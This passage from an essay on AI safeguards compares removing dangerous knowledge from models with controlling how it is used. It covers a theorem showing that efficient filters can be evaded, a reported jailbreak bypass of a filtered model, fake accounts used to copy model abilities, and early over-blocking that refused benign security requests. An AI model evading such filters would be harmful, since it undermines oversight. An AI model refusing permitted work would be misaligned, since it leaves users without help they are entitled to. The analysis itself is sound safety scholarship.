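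The proof rests on three assumptions. First, the filter is much faster than the model. This is realistic because companies run filters on every request and want them to be cheap. Someone would also have to make sure that a filter as powerful as the model was safe. Second, the filter's developer can test prompts on the model but cannot inspect its weights while it is in use. Third, some puzzles are quick to create but take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, whose security depends on unproven assumptions, as is usual in cryptography.

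Filtering a model's answers instead of its prompts is also difficult. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there are a second model of about the same speed and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They are concerned with answers whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

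The theorem concerns what can exist, so it doesn't predict how often a filter will fail on any particular product. Ball and colleagues built the model in the proof specifically for it, and they acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived. But they reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in 2016. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter will make an arbitrary model safe without looking inside the model.

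Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model itself. This gives limited support to removal. A model with less dangerous knowledge has less to reveal when a prompt gets past the filter, but the same prompt can also describe the missing concept. Their theorem weakens the case for filtering inputs and outputs, which was Shumailov and colleagues' remedy for ununlearning, but it doesn't provide a better alternative.

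### Checking the person

Supporters of use control can answer that a company could decide some requests by checking who is asking instead of judging the wording, as a bank checks a customer's identity before allowing a withdrawal.

The same reasoning applies to requests that are harmful from one person and ordinary from another. In a penetration test, a security specialist tries to break into a system at its owner's request, using the same techniques as a criminal. Anthropic classes such tasks as "high-risk dual use" and says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. No filter can determine that from the request alone, however well it interprets language, because a criminal can write exactly what the specialist would write.

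Access rules reduce the need to classify requests, but how much depends on what they restrict. If a company gives a model only to organizations it has vetted, it can keep everyone else out without examining their requests. If it also gives the public the same model with some subjects restricted, it needs a filter for unvetted users that recognizes requests about those subjects, however they are worded.

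Checks on users can also fail. Someone can steal an account, and an employee of a vetted organization can misuse one. A company usually can't tell whether an ordinary account belongs to a student or a professional hacker. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic describes attempts to copy its models' abilities with thousands of fake accounts. Strict checks also shut out honest users. When Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, only certain American organizations could use it.

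### One model under two names

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a clear current example of controlling how knowledge is used without removing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. Fable and Mythos can therefore give different answers to the same question, even though the underlying model is the same.

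The system began with Fable 5. Separate AI models check each request, and if one detects a restricted subject, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and users are told. At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Switching to a weaker model has some of the effect of removal, because the model that answers has less ability to misuse. But the company doesn't have to delete anything, and vetted users keep full access.

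The filters blocked too much at first, as Anthropic had warned. SC Media reported complaints from security researchers, including one at IBM who wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Anthropic had deliberately set a wide safety margin, so a request had to look clearly harmless to pass. With Fable 5.1, it began letting the public look for software flaws while still blocking the development of attacks that exploit them. It expected these changes to reduce how often its cybersecurity filters intervened by about 60%.

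Anthropic also published scores that can be used to estimate how much the safeguards still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since the two are the same model, the safeguards probably account for most of the five-point difference. Unlearning with RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 22 points, though the comparison is rough because the models and tests are so different. Unlearning can also make a model worse at everything, whereas a filter inconveniences people who ask about restricted subjects.

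The evidence on how well the filters hold is mixed. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a general jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Within weeks, a bypass led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. It returned on 1 July with a new filter that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The original filter had missed part of the closure, as the theorem and the unlearning experiments suggest it would. Anthropic could withdraw the model and repair the gap only because it had kept the weights.

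### When the weights are public

None of these controls work once a model's weights are released. Bogen and colleagues note that system-level filters cannot be built into open weights. A company that builds a product on the weights can add its own filters, but someone who wants the forbidden knowledge can run the model without any, and the developer has no accounts to check or traffic to monitor.

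The developer therefore has to do everything before release. It can filter the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, or distill an unlearned model into a fresh one. If tests show that the dangerous ability is still there, as they did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the developer can only accept the risk or keep the weights private. Moonshot accepted the risk on the grounds that more capable closed models were already available, but those models may have had safeguards that an open model can't enforce.

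Controlling use, like removing knowledge, mostly delays access to a skill, even if the model's weights stay private. A competitor can train a model on a closed model's answers, and Anthropic warns that abilities copied this way could end up in models without adequate safeguards. Open models also improve on their own. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with tools already available, so restricting Mythos will become less valuable as freely available models catch up with it.

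Control over a model's use is still worth having, because companies often don't know how dangerous their models are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A company can relax a restriction that proves too cautious, but it has no remedy if it releases the weights and the model proves more dangerous than it expected.

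### Can people lose dangerous knowledge?

Governments tried to keep dangerous knowledge secret long before language models existed. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tested how much protection secrecy gave. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics to design a nuclear bomb with access only to unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Nautilus reports that the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject.

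The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, it concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The physicists had in effect worked from a description. Nobody told them how to design the weapon, but they knew what it had to do and, unlike the original designers, they knew that other people had succeeded.

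In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that much of what designers know is tacit. People learn it through practice and from each other, and nobody has written it down. They conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

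In a summary of their work for The Independent, they write that the physicists of the wartime bomb project expected the design to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes the idea further and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

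The two cases can be reconciled because the three physicists only had to produce a design, which is explicit knowledge. Building the weapon would have also required a good deal of tacit knowledge. Clever outsiders can apparently rebuild the written part of a subject in about three years, but the practical part may be lost if people stop practising it.

For people, this supports the argument that removing knowledge helps by making it harder to rebuild. Three years is a long delay, and a government could do a lot in that time. The comparison holds only partly for language models. They learn mostly from text, so they start with the explicit part of a subject, which is easier to rebuild, and they may need far less than three years. A model that has practised a skill may also have something like tacit knowledge, which isn't written down in any of its training documents. A profession loses such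 knowledge when experts retire without successors. A model stores it in its weights, which stay the same once downloaded and which anyone who has them can copy exactly.

### Matching the goal to the purpose

The choice between removing knowledge and controlling its use also depends on why someone wants it gone. A privacy request often concerns the record itself, in which case hiding it is not enough. Researchers often interpret Europe's right to erasure as covering trained models, although lawyers still debate this. Courts have sometimes asked for less, as in a 2019 ruling, cited by Bogen and colleagues, in which the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain results out of searches in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. For an arbitrary fact such as Oakmoor's birthday, removal is possible in principle and worth the trouble. If the worry is that a model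 will infer someone's illness from ordinary details, there may be no record to remove, and only controlling the model's answers can help.

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the ideas or facts expressed. The exact wording of a novel is close to arbitrary, so a model trained without any copy of it should be unable to recite it at length. A cartoon character is easier to rebuild. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were holiday photographs from Disney World. A filter on the output can catch close copies, but it can't reliably identify parody, which American law may allow and which even courts find difficult to judge.

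For dangerous skills, the test is whether the model gives someone a harmful ability they would otherwise lack, and nobody has a right to have a particular document erased. Specialist facts with few good uses are reasonable candidates for removal. Skills such as finding software flaws have many good uses and overlap with ordinary programming, so removing them sacrifices more useful ability and achieves less. The table shows how this reasoning applies to models whose developers keep the weights and to models whose weights are public.

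| Purpose | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Removal of the person's records when the company next trains a model. Output filters in the meantime, and permanently against guesses about the person. | Removal before release. A later request can change only future versions. |
| Copyright | Removal of unlicensed copies before training, with output filters against close imitations. | Removal of unlicensed copies before training. Anyone who builds a product on the model has to add the filters. |
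| Dangerous skills | Mainly use control, with vetted access for legitimate work. Removal of specialist facts as a second barrier. | Removal before release, followed by tests of retraining and of supplied texts. If the skill survives and is too dangerous, the developer should keep the weights private. |
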